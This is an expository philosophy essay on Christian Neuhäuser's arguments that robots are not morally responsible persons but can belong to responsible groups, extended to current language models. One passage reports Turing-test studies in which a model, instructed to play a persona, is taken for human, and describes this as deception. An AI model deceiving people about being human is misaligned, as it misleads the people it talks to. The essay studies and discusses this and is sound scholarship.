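# Christian Neuhäuser's German-language writing on robots and moral responsibility

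## The texts and the question they address

Christian Neuhäuser is a German philosopher who writes on responsibility, dignity and economic justice. Between 2012 and 2015 he published three book chapters, two in German and one in English, on robots and artificial intelligence as a moral problem. They belong to robot ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with how people should build, use and treat robots, and whether a robot could have moral duties. The practical worry behind them is that more and more robots move and choose without a person directing each step, and when such a machine hurts somebody, it can be hard to find anyone who fairly deserves the blame.

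Neuhäuser has been a professor of practical philosophy at TU Dortmund University since 2014. According to phil.cologne's *About Christian Neuhäuser*, he received his doctorate from Potsdam in 2010 with a dissertation on the moral status of companies. His best-known later work is on wealth, especially *Reichtum als moralisches Problem* ("Wealth as a moral problem", 2018). Robots are a side interest that grew out of his work on companies.

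### From companies to robots

In *Unternehmen als moralische Akteure* ("Companies as moral agents", 2011), the book that grew out of his dissertation, Neuhäuser argues that a company, and not only the people who work for it, can act and be morally responsible. This bears on robots because a company is not a human being. If a company can be responsible, then being human cannot be a requirement for responsibility, and anyone who wants to exclude robots has to name a different one.

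"Künstliche Intelligenz und ihr moralischer Standpunkt" ("Artificial intelligence and its moral standpoint") appeared a year later, on pages 23 to 42 of *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* ("Beyond human and machine"), edited by the legal scholar Susanne Beck. The title raises the question of whether an artificial intelligence could have its own moral position from which to judge what is right.

The main German text is "Roboter und moralische Verantwortung" ("Robots and moral responsibility"), a chapter on pages 269 to 286 of Eric Hilgendorf's *Robotik im Kontext von Recht und Moral* (2014). In it, Neuhäuser focuses on responsibility, asking what place it has where robots take part in events. Later writers cite the chapter chiefly for the term "responsibility network" (*Verantwortungsnetzwerk*), meaning a set of parties who stand in different relations of responsibility to one complex activity.

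The English chapter, "Some Sceptical Remarks Regarding Robot Responsibility and a Way Forward", followed in 2015 in *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a collection edited by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. Neuhäuser opens it with a dialogue from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which two characters disagree over whether a crew member who turned out to be a machine was only a thing. He then asks whether one can understand robots as agents with moral responsibility. He answers that at present there is no reason to, though robots can still belong to responsible groups.

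The evidence for what these texts contain is uneven. The sources for the English chapter are Neuhäuser's own abstract, notes and bibliography. The main source for the 2014 German chapter is a two-part survey of robot ethics by the philosopher Janina Loh, which draws on the chapter and is available in full. The sources for the 2011 book and the 2012 chapter are bibliographical entries and later writing by Neuhäuser and others. The English chapter may not show what the 2014 chapter says, although the two appeared within about a year of each other and share a subject. Neuhäuser's English bibliography lists the 2011 book and the 2012 chapter but omits the 2014 chapter, so it does not show how closely the English and 2014 chapters agree.

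No text, interview or talk by Neuhäuser on artificial intelligence has been found for the years after 2015, up to 2026. The publication list on TU Dortmund's page *Prof. Dr. Christian Neuhäuser* has no title on the subject, but this is weak evidence because the list is a selection and also omits the robot chapters. The lectures listed on the Catholic Academy in Bavaria's page *Prof. Dr Christian Neuhäuser* are slightly stronger evidence, since the latest, from November 2024, was about public finances and justice between generations. Among his current projects, the closest to the subject is one on the ethics of state mass surveillance, which runs from 2025 to 2028.

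### A volume by lawyers and philosophers

Hilgendorf is a professor of law at Würzburg, and his 301-page volume is the third in the series "Robotik und Recht" ("Robotics and law"), which Nomos published in Baden-Baden. He edits the series with Beck, so both of Neuhäuser's German chapters on machines appeared in books by the same pair of legal scholars. The series reached its ninth volume in 2016 with Sabine Gless and Kurt Seelmann's *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*.

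Hilgendorf's volume starts from the observation that robots are now used outside the factory, on the battlefield, in hospitals and in homes. Its seventeen contributors ask whether existing legal and moral concepts apply to dealings between humans and machines, or whether new ones are needed. At least five contributors hold doctorates in law and one in medicine, and Neuhäuser is among the few philosophers. Much of the book deals with concrete topics. Elisa May writes about robots and workplace safety law, and two chapters discuss automated driving, one of them covering the legal problems of automated systems in road traffic.

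Neuhäuser's subject is moral responsibility, which is somewhat different from legal liability. A legislature can decide that the keeper of a robot must pay for the harm it does, but it cannot decide that the keeper deserves blame. So if the moral concept of responsibility does not fit a case involving a robot, a new statute will not make it fit, and the philosopher has to find out exactly where it fails to fit.

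### What it means to be responsible

An invented case will help explain the terms. A small wheeled robot carries parcels along the pavement. Nobody steers it, and it has learned to get round obstacles from thousands of earlier trips. One afternoon it swerves to avoid a dog and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist.

In one sense the robot is plainly responsible, because it caused the fall. Being a cause is enough for this causal responsibility. People also say that the rain is responsible for the wet street, an example that Loh (2017) uses in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* ("Responsibility and robot ethics"). Loh considers this metaphorical, because rain cannot answer for anything. The German word for responsibility, *Verantwortung*, contains the word for "answer", and Loh builds a minimal definition on this. On this definition, to be responsible is to be able to account for oneself.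 The account concerns norms and expectations as well as causes, and whoever demands it assumes that the other person will approach the matter with integrity and reflection.

Moral responsibility, then, means being answerable for an action or its results in a way that can make praise, blame or punishment deserved. Desert matters to Neuhäuser. In a note to the English chapter, he points to the merit-based concept of responsibility, on which the responsible person deserves a punishment or a reward, and refers to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). This concept requires more than Loh's minimal definition. The firm that runs the delivery robot, for example, may well owe the pedestrian an explanation even if nobody in the firm deserves punishment.

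Loh also divides the concept of responsibility into five elements, all of which must be specified before a claim about responsibility is complete. In Loh's example, a thief (the subject) answers for a theft (the object) before a court (the authority). The victim is the person to whom the answer is due (the addressee), and criminal law supplies the standard (the normative criteria). In the case of the delivery robot, the subject is difficult to identify, but the other four elements are fairly easy. The object is the broken wrist, the addressee is the pedestrian, the authority may be a court or other people's judgement, and the standard is the ordinary duty to take care on a pavement.

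Who can fill that place depends on certain conditions. In his notes, Neuhäuser traces two of them to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what they had some power over. Under the knowledge condition, they must have been in a position to know what they were doing. Suppose a technician watches the robot through its camera and has a stop button. If the technician sees the pedestrian and does nothing, both conditions hold. If the camera has failed without warning, the technician still has control but lacks knowledge. A bystander across the road who sees the collision coming has the knowledge but cannot stop the robot. Ignorance is not always an excuse. A technician who had ignored a week of warnings about the camera would be much more open to blame.

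Loh gives a longer list in three groups: the ability to communicate, the ability to act, and judgement. The ability to act includes Aristotle's two conditions, as awareness of consequences and influence over events, along with a sense of context and the unity of a person over time. Judgement covers reflection, rationality, and the capacity to make promises and be relied on. Many philosophers would add free will, but Loh counts it at most as something that the ability to act presupposes. In Loh's account, all these abilities come in degrees, and so does responsibility. This allows that a machine could have a very small amount of responsibility, which an all-or-nothing concept would rule out.

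### Looking back and looking forward

So far the case has involved backward-looking responsibility, which concerns something that already happened and usually takes the form of blame. But the firm also has a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to ensure that its robots do not knock anyone over in the future. The same sentence can often express both meanings. Loh's example is the claim that humans are responsible for climate change, which may mean that they caused the present state of the climate or that it is their job to improve it.

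The distinction is useful here because it may turn out that nobody deserves blame for the broken wrist, while several people now have a duty to retrain the robot, slow it down near dogs, or take it off the pavement. In the same year as the German robot chapter, Neuhäuser published the article "Structural Injustice and the Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility", which is listed in the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's page *Christian Neuhäuser*. Structural injustice is harm that results from the workings of a whole society, so looking for one culprit achieves little. An accident with a machine that many people built, trained and deployed is similar.

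### Agents and patients

Whether the robot could do wrong and whether anyone could wrong it are different questions, though they are easy to confuse. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and have duties. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. The pedestrian is both. The dog is, on most views, a moral patient, but it has no duties, and the same is true of a baby.

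In the second part of *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, Loh (2018) divides robot ethics into work on robots as possible agents and work on robots as possible patients. Loh defines patients very broadly, as anything with moral value, even if that value is only instrumental, so an expensive car or a smartphone counts. Under a narrower definition, a vandal who kicks a delivery robot to pieces wrongs its owner, but wrongs the robot only if it has interests of its own.

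Scholars disagree about how the two circles, moral agents and moral patients, relate to each other. Loh holds that every moral agent is also a bearer of moral value, though not the other way round. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose 2004 article on artificial agents is a standard reference, also think that there must be some connection between being an agent and being a patient. Neuhäuser disagrees with them in a note to the English chapter. He suggests that agency and patiency might rest on quite different properties, for instance rationality for agency and sentience, the capacity to feel, for patiency. Then there could be moral agents that nobody can wrong. This seems right as a point about the concepts, and it lets one ask whether a robot is responsible without first settling whether it feels anything.

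### The responsibility gap

If the robot is not a moral agent and no human meets the conditions of control and knowledge, nobody can be the subject of responsibility. This responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be fairly answerable for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote his dissertation on automata as bearers of rights, explained the idea to a German magazine in Reisener and Lehr's *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch* (2012). He compares it to an earthquake in which a house collapses even though its builders followed the building code, so no person is at fault. Matthias thinks that machines that learn and act unsupervised can put people in a similar position. The programmer of a self-driving car can test it extensively and still not foresee every situation on the road, and it would be unjust to blame the programmer for behaviour that nobody could predict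 or control.

The argument depends on how strictly one takes "nobody could predict". The delivery robot's engineers could not have foreseen this dog and this pedestrian, but they could have foreseen that a robot which swerves will sooner or later swerve into someone, and a firm that still sends it out has chosen to accept that risk. Matthias allows for this, since he holds the operator responsible in many accidents and sees a gap only in some. Misselhorn's *Roboterethik* defines the gap more cautiously, as arising where neither programmers nor users can carry the *full* responsibility, so each could still carry part of it. Other philosophers play the problem down further. Champagne (2025) cites Tigard, who denies that there is any such problem, and Königs, who accepts that the gap exists but sees no harm in it.

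Matthias sees two ways to respond. A state can treat the accident like an earthquake, for which nobody is responsible, or it can look for someone to hold responsible. If no human can fairly be held responsible, perhaps only the machine is left. He finds this easy enough for compensation, since the law could adopt the fiction that the car is responsible and have it insured, much as a company is liable for damage as a legal entity. Guilt is harder to assign to a machine. Matthias said in 2012 that moral responsibility demands so much of its bearer that machines meeting those demands were unlikely to appear in the near future.

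## Why robots are not morally responsible

One response to the responsibility gap is to blame the machine itself. Neuhäuser's English chapter contains an argument against this way out. As a list of premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only persons can be morally responsible.
2. To be a person, an entity must meet the conditions set out in Daniel Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976).
3. At present there is no reason to think that any robot meets them all.

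So there is currently no reason to see robots as responsible agents. Neuhäuser does not claim that a machine could never be responsible, and new evidence about what machines can do could overturn the third premise.

In the first premise, "person" can include more than human beings, so the premise need not exclude companies, which Neuhäuser had earlier argued can be responsible. Dennett thinks human beings are just the only persons anyone has recognised so far. He distinguishes a metaphysical notion of a person, roughly an intelligent, conscious and feeling agent, from a moral notion, roughly an agent who is accountable and has rights and responsibilities. On the moral notion, the first premise is true almost by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the other two premises.

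### Dennett's six conditions

Dennett starts from six familiar claims about persons and thinks each is correct on some interpretation. Persons are rational. Other people ascribe mental states to them. Whether something is a person depends partly on the attitude others take towards it. A person can return this attitude, can communicate in words, and is conscious in a way that other creatures are not.

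The first three conditions go together and are easy to meet. Dennett defines an "intentional system" as anything whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Treating a chess computer this way is the only good strategy for playing against it. Even a potted ivy that grows round a corner because it "wants" light is a very low-grade intentional system. The delivery robot also qualifies, because it "wants" to reach an address and "believes" that a dog is in the way. For Dennett, there is no further question of whether it *really* believes this.

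The fourth condition, reciprocity, is harder to meet because the system must itself treat others as having beliefs and desires. A dog that begs for supper may not do this, since it may regard its master as a supper machine that begging switches on. Deception is better evidence, because a deceiver tries to produce a false belief. Dennett discusses a dog that scratched at the front door until its owner got up, and then took his chair. Dennett is not convinced, since the dog may have learned only that scratching brings its owner to the door. Likewise, the delivery robot may forecast where a pedestrian will step without having any beliefs about the pedestrian's mind.

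For the fifth condition, verbal communication, Dennett draws on the philosopher Paul Grice. On Grice's analysis, a speaker who means something intends the hearer to respond in a certain way, to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because of that recognition. In Dennett's example, he leaves out some china that his daughter has broken, for his wife to see. He wants his wife to believe something, but his plan works even if she never notices that he has one, so he has not told her anything. He thought that programming a computer in Fortran was not communication either, because success did not depend on the machine recognising anyone's intention.

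The sixth condition, self-consciousness, connects personhood to responsibility. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett argues that people are responsible for an action only if they were aware of what they were doing, because only then can they answer when someone asks why they did it. Someone who cannot exchange reasons in this way cannot be argued out of anything. Dennett adds Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, which is a wish to be moved to act by a particular desire. A smoker has one if they want their desire to quit to outweigh their desire to smoke. Frankfurt calls creatures without such volitions "wantons" and includes animals and small children in this group. Dennett thinks that acting on a second-order volition requires questioning and persuading oneself as one would another person.

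The fifth condition depends on the fourth, and the sixth on the fifth, so anything that fails the fourth also fails the other two. But meeting all six would not prove that something is a person. Dennett considers personhood an ideal that human beings only approximate, and he thinks any threshold for it would be arbitrary. This does little harm to Neuhäuser's argument as long as robots fall far short of the ideal, but it would be a problem if they came close.

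Neuhäuser's abstract judges the conditions for moral responsibility together, without saying which ones robots fail, but his notes concentrate on language. He remarks that it is not enough for language to have propositional content, since in a sense animal signals have that too. The important distinction is Gottlob Frege's, between what a name refers to and how the name presents it. For example, Lewis Carroll and Charles Dodgson were the same man, but a speaker can use both names without knowing this.

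Neuhäuser then mentions two chatbots. He thought that anyone who knew Cleverbot was a machine could easily see that it was not human. He notes that Eugene Goostman "is said to have passed" the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages and tries to tell machine from human. If robots fail at language, then on Dennett's ordering they also fail at self-consciousness. So robots in 2015 probably met the first three conditions and failed at least the last two.

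According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Dennett wrote in 1997 that many computers were already intentional systems but could not yet reflect on their own mental states. He thought a machine might one day be able to, and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would qualify for moral responsibility.

### Weaker kinds of moral agency

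Perhaps personhood is simply too much to ask. Neuhäuser considers three accounts that ask for less, which he calls "downgraded" versions of moral agency.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use the term "functional morality" for a machine's capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges without full human understanding. They rate machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. An autopilot scores high on autonomy and low on sensitivity, while a program that teaches medical ethics does the reverse. Their concern is practical, since a bomb-disposal robot may have to choose which bomb to defuse first. They want it to choose well, regardless of what philosophers decide about its inner life.

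In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor distinguishes four classes of agent. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, like the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduce the need to exploit children. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information, apply general principles to different situations and work out what to do when those principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do. Moor recommends that engineers aim for explicit agents.

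Floridi and Sanders (2004) give the least demanding account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They call it "mind-less morality" because it requires no mental states. An agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules that govern these changes. Whether it meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features that an observer chooses to describe. Morality is a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the delivery robot keeps learning in service and the threshold is "no injuries", then on this account it is a moral agent, and it became evil when it broke the pedestrian's wrist.

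None of this closes the responsibility gap. Floridi and Sanders say that their agents can be accountable but not responsible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two compare these agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which people correct without holding them responsible. Moor would repair or reprogram a faulty robot that is not a full agent. Neuhäuser makes the stronger claim that such machines are not moral agents at all. He objects, at least with regard to the robotics of his day, that all three accounts give too little weight to the fact that morality is a practical matter and that reasonable people disagree about it.

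Reasonable moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right among people who all reason competently and in good faith. Suppose the delivery robot can avoid a dog only by taking a small risk of knocking over a pedestrian. Some people think that no dog is worth any risk to a human, others would accept a small one, and both sides may be reasoning well. An engineer can settle the matter for the robot by entering a threshold for acceptable risk, but the robot cannot question that threshold, defend it to the pedestrian, or reconsider it after hearing from the dog's owner. Neuhäuser holds that a moral agent must be able to deliberate in this way about the moral value of reasons. This is probably also what he means by the practical character of morality, since people have to work out together what to do before a threshold is useful.

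The objection is strongest against Floridi and Sanders, who give no guidance on where the threshold should lie. It limits functional morality more than it refutes it. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, concludes that machines are unlikely to achieve full moral competence, but that moral machines may still be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less. Moor had also seen the difficulty. Because people disagree about ethics, he would judge a robot mainly by the justifications it gives, rather than by whether its decisions match human ones. A robot that could justify its choices as well as a good human decision-maker would do much of what Neuhäuser asks. In 2009, though, Moor considered even a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic, so Neuhäuser's objection to him is mostly about what engineers had managed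 to build.

### Children, animals and sympathy

Misselhorn, who edited the volume containing Neuhäuser's English chapter, thinks he requires too much for moral agency. According to a note by Neuhäuser, she holds that being able to act for moral reasons is enough. Small children and animals that act out of sympathy would then be moral agents, and robots could be too. Neuhäuser replies that such creatures cannot deliberate about whether their reasons are good. In his view, they act for reasons that merely happen to agree with morality, not for moral reasons.

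Neuhäuser's reply seems to fail as an account of acting for moral reasons because it does not allow for someone who responds to such reasons but cannot explain them or weigh them against other considerations. A three-year-old who gives her teddy bear to her crying brother is an example. She responds to his distress, which is what makes helping him right, so it is no coincidence that she does the right thing. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, by contrast, gives correct change because cheating is bad for business and would cheat if it paid, so his reason merely happens to be in line with morality.

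It works better as an account of responsibility. Suppose that the next day the girl comforts her brother with a toy she has taken from another child. The same sympathy now leads her to do something wrong, and she cannot yet ask whether she should follow it. Few people would think she deserves serious blame. This fits Dennett's view that responsibility requires someone who can listen to reason. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) also denies that toddlers are moral agents, but gives a different reason, that they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. One could reasonably accept Misselhorn's use of "agent" and keep "responsible" for those who can deliberate. If responsibility comes in degrees, as Loh holds, the girl may have a little and will acquire more.

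Many adults might also fail Neuhäuser's test. Most people who jump into a river to save a drowning stranger would pass even if they did not first consider the moral value of their reasons, because Neuhäuser writes that agents must be *able* to deliberate, and they could do so afterwards. People who have taken over their morality from parents or a church and have never questioned it are harder cases. Semler similarly points out that it is unclear whether most humans have the deep and integrated understanding of moral life that some definitions of moral agency require. Semler prefers a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one's own, and applying the reasoning to a similar case. Most adults can do this, and few three-year-olds can. Neuhäuser's requirement is reasonable if it means something like this,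 but if it means a considered position on every contested question, hardly anyone is a moral agent.

### Agency without feeling

None of these abilities obviously involves feeling, which is one reason Neuhäuser suggests that agency may rest on rationality and patiency on sentience. His scepticism therefore does not depend on the common argument that machines cannot be responsible because they cannot feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Carissa Véliz, who calls computers "moral zombies" because they lack sentience, and other critics who object that one cannot punish something that cannot suffer. If Neuhäuser is right, a machine could be an agent without feeling anything, and one that felt pain might be no more of an agent than the dog.

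Semler defends the first half of this at length. On Semler's account, a being can act intentionally, have moral concepts, and respond to and understand moral reasons without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. It could learn that pain is bad and how it affects people without ever having been in pain. Semler does require access consciousness, which means that information is available for use in reasoning and memory. Dennett's sixth condition fits this quite well, since questioning one's own motives seems to depend more on access to information than on feeling.

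Desert is more difficult, since it is unclear what punishment or reward an entity without feelings could deserve. Semler answers that praise meant to please a non-conscious agent would be out of place, but that the agent could still be praiseworthy. That seems plausible for praise and blame as judgements, but much less so for punishment, which normally has to be unwelcome to whoever receives it. So separating agency from patiency works well for moral agency, but only partly for the merit-based responsibility that Neuhäuser has in mind.

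### Do the premises hold for language models?

Unlike the first two premises, the third depends on the state of technology, and the evidence about language has changed greatly since Cleverbot. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen report a randomised Turing test in which the judge had to tell a machine from a human in the same game. In earlier tests of this kind, judges had detected older language models more than 90% of the time. According to *Who are you?* (2026), judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a persona. In a simpler game with over 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, players facing a bot recognised it only 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in a Finnish-language test, even though 83% of the participants used language models at least monthly and so had some idea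 of what to look for.

The one contrary result comes from Temtsin's *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which set no time limit. Only one participant mistook the model for a human. Participants needed more than five minutes, so short games may well overstate the machine's ability to pass as human. But the model was GPT-4, which also did much worse than GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's experiments, so this result is a poor basis for claims about the models of late 2026.

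A system can fool a judge without meeting Dennett's fifth condition, so the comparison with Fortran is more useful here. If a user types "my train leaves in ten minutes and I can't find the platform", the message succeeds only if the system treats it as a request for help. It is natural to describe this as recognising the user's intention, and Dennett's theory requires only that ascribing a mental state predicts behaviour well. A model that keeps up a false persona against a suspicious judge also looks like Dennett's clearest case of higher-order intention, which is deception. Current models can also explain why an admirer of Carroll may never have heard of Dodgson. By the standards Neuhäuser adopted, the argument from language has lost most of its force.

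Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, disputes this. Keshet argues that a language model's intentionality is only derived, presumably from the people whose text it learned from. Keshet also argues that its outputs are not guided by reasons, and that the randomness in its word selection is not choice. Anyone who uses Dennett's theory cannot easily adopt the first point, because Dennett rejects the distinction between really having beliefs and behaving in ways that beliefs predict well. Neuhäuser would have to replace the second premise with something more demanding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the wider debate as one between accommodating views, on which a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent, and sceptical views, on which current systems at best act in accordance with reasons and not for them. Neuhäuser drew the sceptics' distinction in arguing against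 Misselhorn.

Language models also complicate his argument from reasonable disagreement, which was aimed at machines with a fixed rule or threshold. A language model can set out the case for the dog and the case for the pedestrian, and revise its answer when someone objects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. The first is the "facsimile problem": it is hard to know whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Testing it on dilemmas unlike anything in that data would help to settle this. The second reason, which seems more serious, is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have a stable standpoint of its own. Reasonable disagreement requires an agent to understand the other side, which models are good at, but also to take a position that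 it will answer for.

Keshet has a point that a model does not own its outputs as commitments, and this point does not depend on derived intentionality. It is close to Dennett's sixth condition. A person who regrets having been cruel can try to become someone who is not tempted by cruelty. A model can write that it regrets a bad answer, but if the next conversation starts afresh, the regret may change nothing. Developers can change how a model decides, and *MoralReason* (2025) is an attempt to train moral decision-making through a model's reasoning, but then the developers, not the model, act on a view of what the model should want. Neuhäuser's verdict therefore still seems right for language models, though on much narrower grounds. In 2015 he could point to machines that could not hold a conversation. Now the case depends on whether a model has lasting commitments that it can examine and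 change for itself, and a system with persistent memory and some influence over its own training would weaken even that case.

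## Groups and networks that include robots

Neuhäuser ends his 2015 abstract with the idea that a machine that is not a moral agent can still be part of one. He bases this idea on his earlier work on companies.

### How a company can be a moral agent

In *Unternehmen als moralische Akteure*, Neuhäuser (2011) asks how far people can hold companies morally accountable. Bleisch (2011) reviews the book in *Unternehmen zur Verantwortung erziehen* and describes the three cases Neuhäuser keeps returning to. Deutsche Bank cut a large number of jobs in 2005 while announcing higher returns for shareholders. Critics called on carmakers to reduce their cars' carbon emissions. And in 2008 Credit Suisse gave away footballs for the European Championship, some of them made by children in Pakistan. Most people are indignant at such cases and want to hold someone responsible.

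Neuhäuser thinks that managers, the obvious candidates, can rarely bear full responsibility, because they often lack information, work under pressure from the company, and do not know exactly who is in charge of what. A board member may realise that the company has damaged the environment but be unable to make this public or release the money for repairs. Expecting this person to put things right alone would require "moral heroism", which Neuhäuser thinks nobody may demand of others. The company has the information and means that its individual employees lack.

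To show that companies can be responsible, and not only that it would be useful if they were, Neuhäuser distinguishes corporations from mere collectives, such as a crowd of demonstrators. Corporations, such as churches, states and armies, have institutions and fixed rules, and in his view only they are agents in their own right. He draws on Michael Bratman's theory of intention. As Bleisch explains, each employee of a clothing company thinks "the company intends that I, as its employee, sell clothes", and not merely "you and I intend that we sell clothes". The company's intentions can be found in its strategies, mission statements and annual reports.

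In a 2011 summary of the argument for readers outside philosophy, Neuhäuser explains why a company's plans are not just its employees' plans added together. The employees jointly ascribe a plan to the company and then feel obliged to follow it. If outsiders blame only the employees, the plan stays as it is, and the employees face opposite demands from their critics and their employer. Only moral pressure on the company itself can resolve this conflict.

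A moral agent must also be able to take up the moral standpoint. Companies respond to moral criticism, though often only strategically, and Neuhäuser takes this as evidence that they understand moral language and can take up that standpoint. Their employees can do so on the company's behalf.

Bleisch praises the book but finds this part more a description of what Neuhäuser seems to meet in the real world than an argument in the strict sense. Other descriptions might make just as much sense. One could agree that "the company's plan" guides employees and still regard the company as a convenient fiction. Neuhäuser's best reply is probably the practical one, that critics who ignore the plan leave untouched what makes employees act as they do.

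### Why a company might qualify where a robot does not

The 2011 argument suggests a reason to hold the company morally responsible but not the delivery robot, although both follow plans that nobody dictates step by step. A company's employees can ask whether its plan is right, discuss this with a critic and change the plan, and they do so as part of the company. The robot's engineers can do the same for the robot, but they are not part of it and are not involved when it swerves round the dog.

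Neuhäuser probably uses "person" in different senses in his 2011 book and his 2015 argument about robots. In the book, he reserves the term "moral person" for beings with dignity and moral rights. Companies have neither, since they cannot feel or suffer, so he rejects Peter French's view that they are moral persons, though he still considers them responsible. In 2015 he argues that robots are not responsible because they fail Dennett's conditions of personhood. The two texts would contradict each other if "person" meant the same in both, but Dennett's conditions concern rationality, communication and self-awareness, not dignity. A company whose board asks whether the company ought to want what it wants might meet them, with its employees doing the thinking.

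A smaller tension concerns children. According to Bleisch, Neuhäuser compares companies to small children, whom others must raise with rules until they behave morally. Yet in a note to the 2015 chapter, he denies that small children who act out of sympathy are moral agents. The comparison is probably about willingness, since companies seldom accept responsibility voluntarily but, unlike a three-year-old, include adults who can deliberate.

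### Groups and networks

Suppose the delivery firm plans to deliver every parcel within an hour, and a dispatcher, a mechanic and the robot each carry out part of this plan. If the robot knocks over the pedestrian in the course of the firm's activity, the firm has to answer for the accident whether or not the robot is an agent, much as it would if its van's brakes had failed.

This can close some responsibility gaps. Perhaps no single engineer had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame, but one department had a file of complaints about swerving robots and another could have reduced their speed. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, doubt that this helps, arguing that often no collection of people has the necessary knowledge and control either, because learning systems surprise even their programmers. That is true of the particular swerve, but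 a firm can know how often its robots swerve and controls whether they are used at all, which is usually enough for a duty to take care.

The term "responsibility network", from the 2014 German chapter, covers more than a firm. In the delivery case, the network might include the firm, the manufacturer of the sensors, the city that allows robots on its pavements and the owner of the dog. These parties share no plan or rules, so by the standards of the 2011 book the network is not an agent and cannot itself be responsible, though its members are responsible, each in a different way. An injured pedestrian can therefore complain to a responsible group as a whole, but when dealing with a network has to find the right member.

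### Responsibility in the handbooks

Neuhäuser's handbook articles help to explain what these different ways are. His article "Unternehmensverantwortung" (2017), in *Handbuch Verantwortung* ("Handbook of responsibility"), covers the responsibility of companies. Bratu (2017) wrote that handbook's more general article on organisations and cooperation, "Korporative und kooperative Verantwortung". Neuhäuser also co-edited *Handbuch Angewandte Ethik* and wrote the articles "Verantwortung" ("Responsibility") and "Wirtschaftsethik" ("Business ethics") for its second edition (Neuhäuser, Raters and Stoecker 2023). Michael Quante and Katja Stoppenbrink wrote the article on robots and cyborgs in the first edition, from 2011.

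Laukötter (2025), in *Dimensionen der Verantwortung*, quotes the definition from the 2023 article on responsibility, under which an agent is responsible to a person or group for an action or event. This definition omits two of the five elements in Loh's analysis, the authority and the normative criteria. It does not require the agent to be human.

Following J. L. Mackie and David Miller, Neuhäuser then distinguishes liable responsibility (*haftende Verantwortung*) from caring responsibility (*sorgende Verantwortung*). Liable responsibility requires people who damage someone else's property to make good the loss. Caring responsibility does not depend on having caused anything. Laukötter gives as examples supporting one's friends and helping a stranger in an emergency. The distinction does not quite match the one between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility, because liability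 also covers the foreseeable future effects of what someone is doing now. In the delivery case, the firm is liable for the broken wrist, while a passer-by who sees the pedestrian on the ground has a caring responsibility to call an ambulance.

### Young and Miller on sharing responsibility

Neuhäuser's 2015 bibliography includes two works each by the political philosophers Iris Marion Young and David Miller, who differ on how to decide who should help when many people could.

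Young's social connection model deals with injustices such as the working conditions in clothing factories. Someone who buys a cheap shirt has not wronged the seamstress in any obvious sense, and nobody can tell which purchase caused which part of her hardship. As Laukötter explains, Young thinks this is typical of structural injustice, which results from many people and organisations pursuing their own aims within accepted rules. Young therefore holds that everyone who helps to keep the process going shares responsibility for changing it, even if they did not direct it, did not intend its results and are not guilty of anything. How much each of them must do depends partly on how much they benefit and how much they can change.

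Miller starts with somebody in need and asks who has to put things right. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001) he considers four candidates: whoever caused the problem, whoever is morally to blame for it, whoever is best able to help, and whoever belongs to the same community as the victim. He thinks no single principle is enough. If only ability counted, for example, the strongest swimmer on a beach would have to rescue every reckless bather. He argues that any of these connections can make someone responsible, and that when several people have one, we have to compare how strong the connections are. In "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011) he adds that justice does not generally require people who have done their fair share to do other people's as well.

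Neuhäuser's abstract mentions neither of them, so it is hard to say how heavily he relies on either for robots. His 2011 book uses similar criteria. According to Bleisch, he assigns duties to companies partly by what each is especially able to do, so pharmaceutical companies should help to fight disease in poor countries and clothing companies should work for better pay for seamstresses. He also counts profiting from injustice as a ground for responsibility. Bleisch objects that being able to help does not by itself create a duty to help, and that the duty to act may fall first on governments. Bleisch also argues that profiting from injustice is not enough, because aid workers who look after victims of war owe their jobs to injustice and it would be absurd to hold that against them.

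Miller's account is less vulnerable to this objection because it does not depend on a single criterion. But neither theory can show that a group containing a robot is a moral agent. They help divide up the work once it is established which agents can bear responsibility.

### Whether the robot gets a share

Hakli and Mäkelä understand Neuhäuser differently. They discuss "hybrid agents", groups of humans and machines that one might treat as collective agents meeting the conditions of moral agency. They cite Neuhäuser's 2015 chapter for the view that the machines in such a group would carry some responsibility for their part in what the group does.

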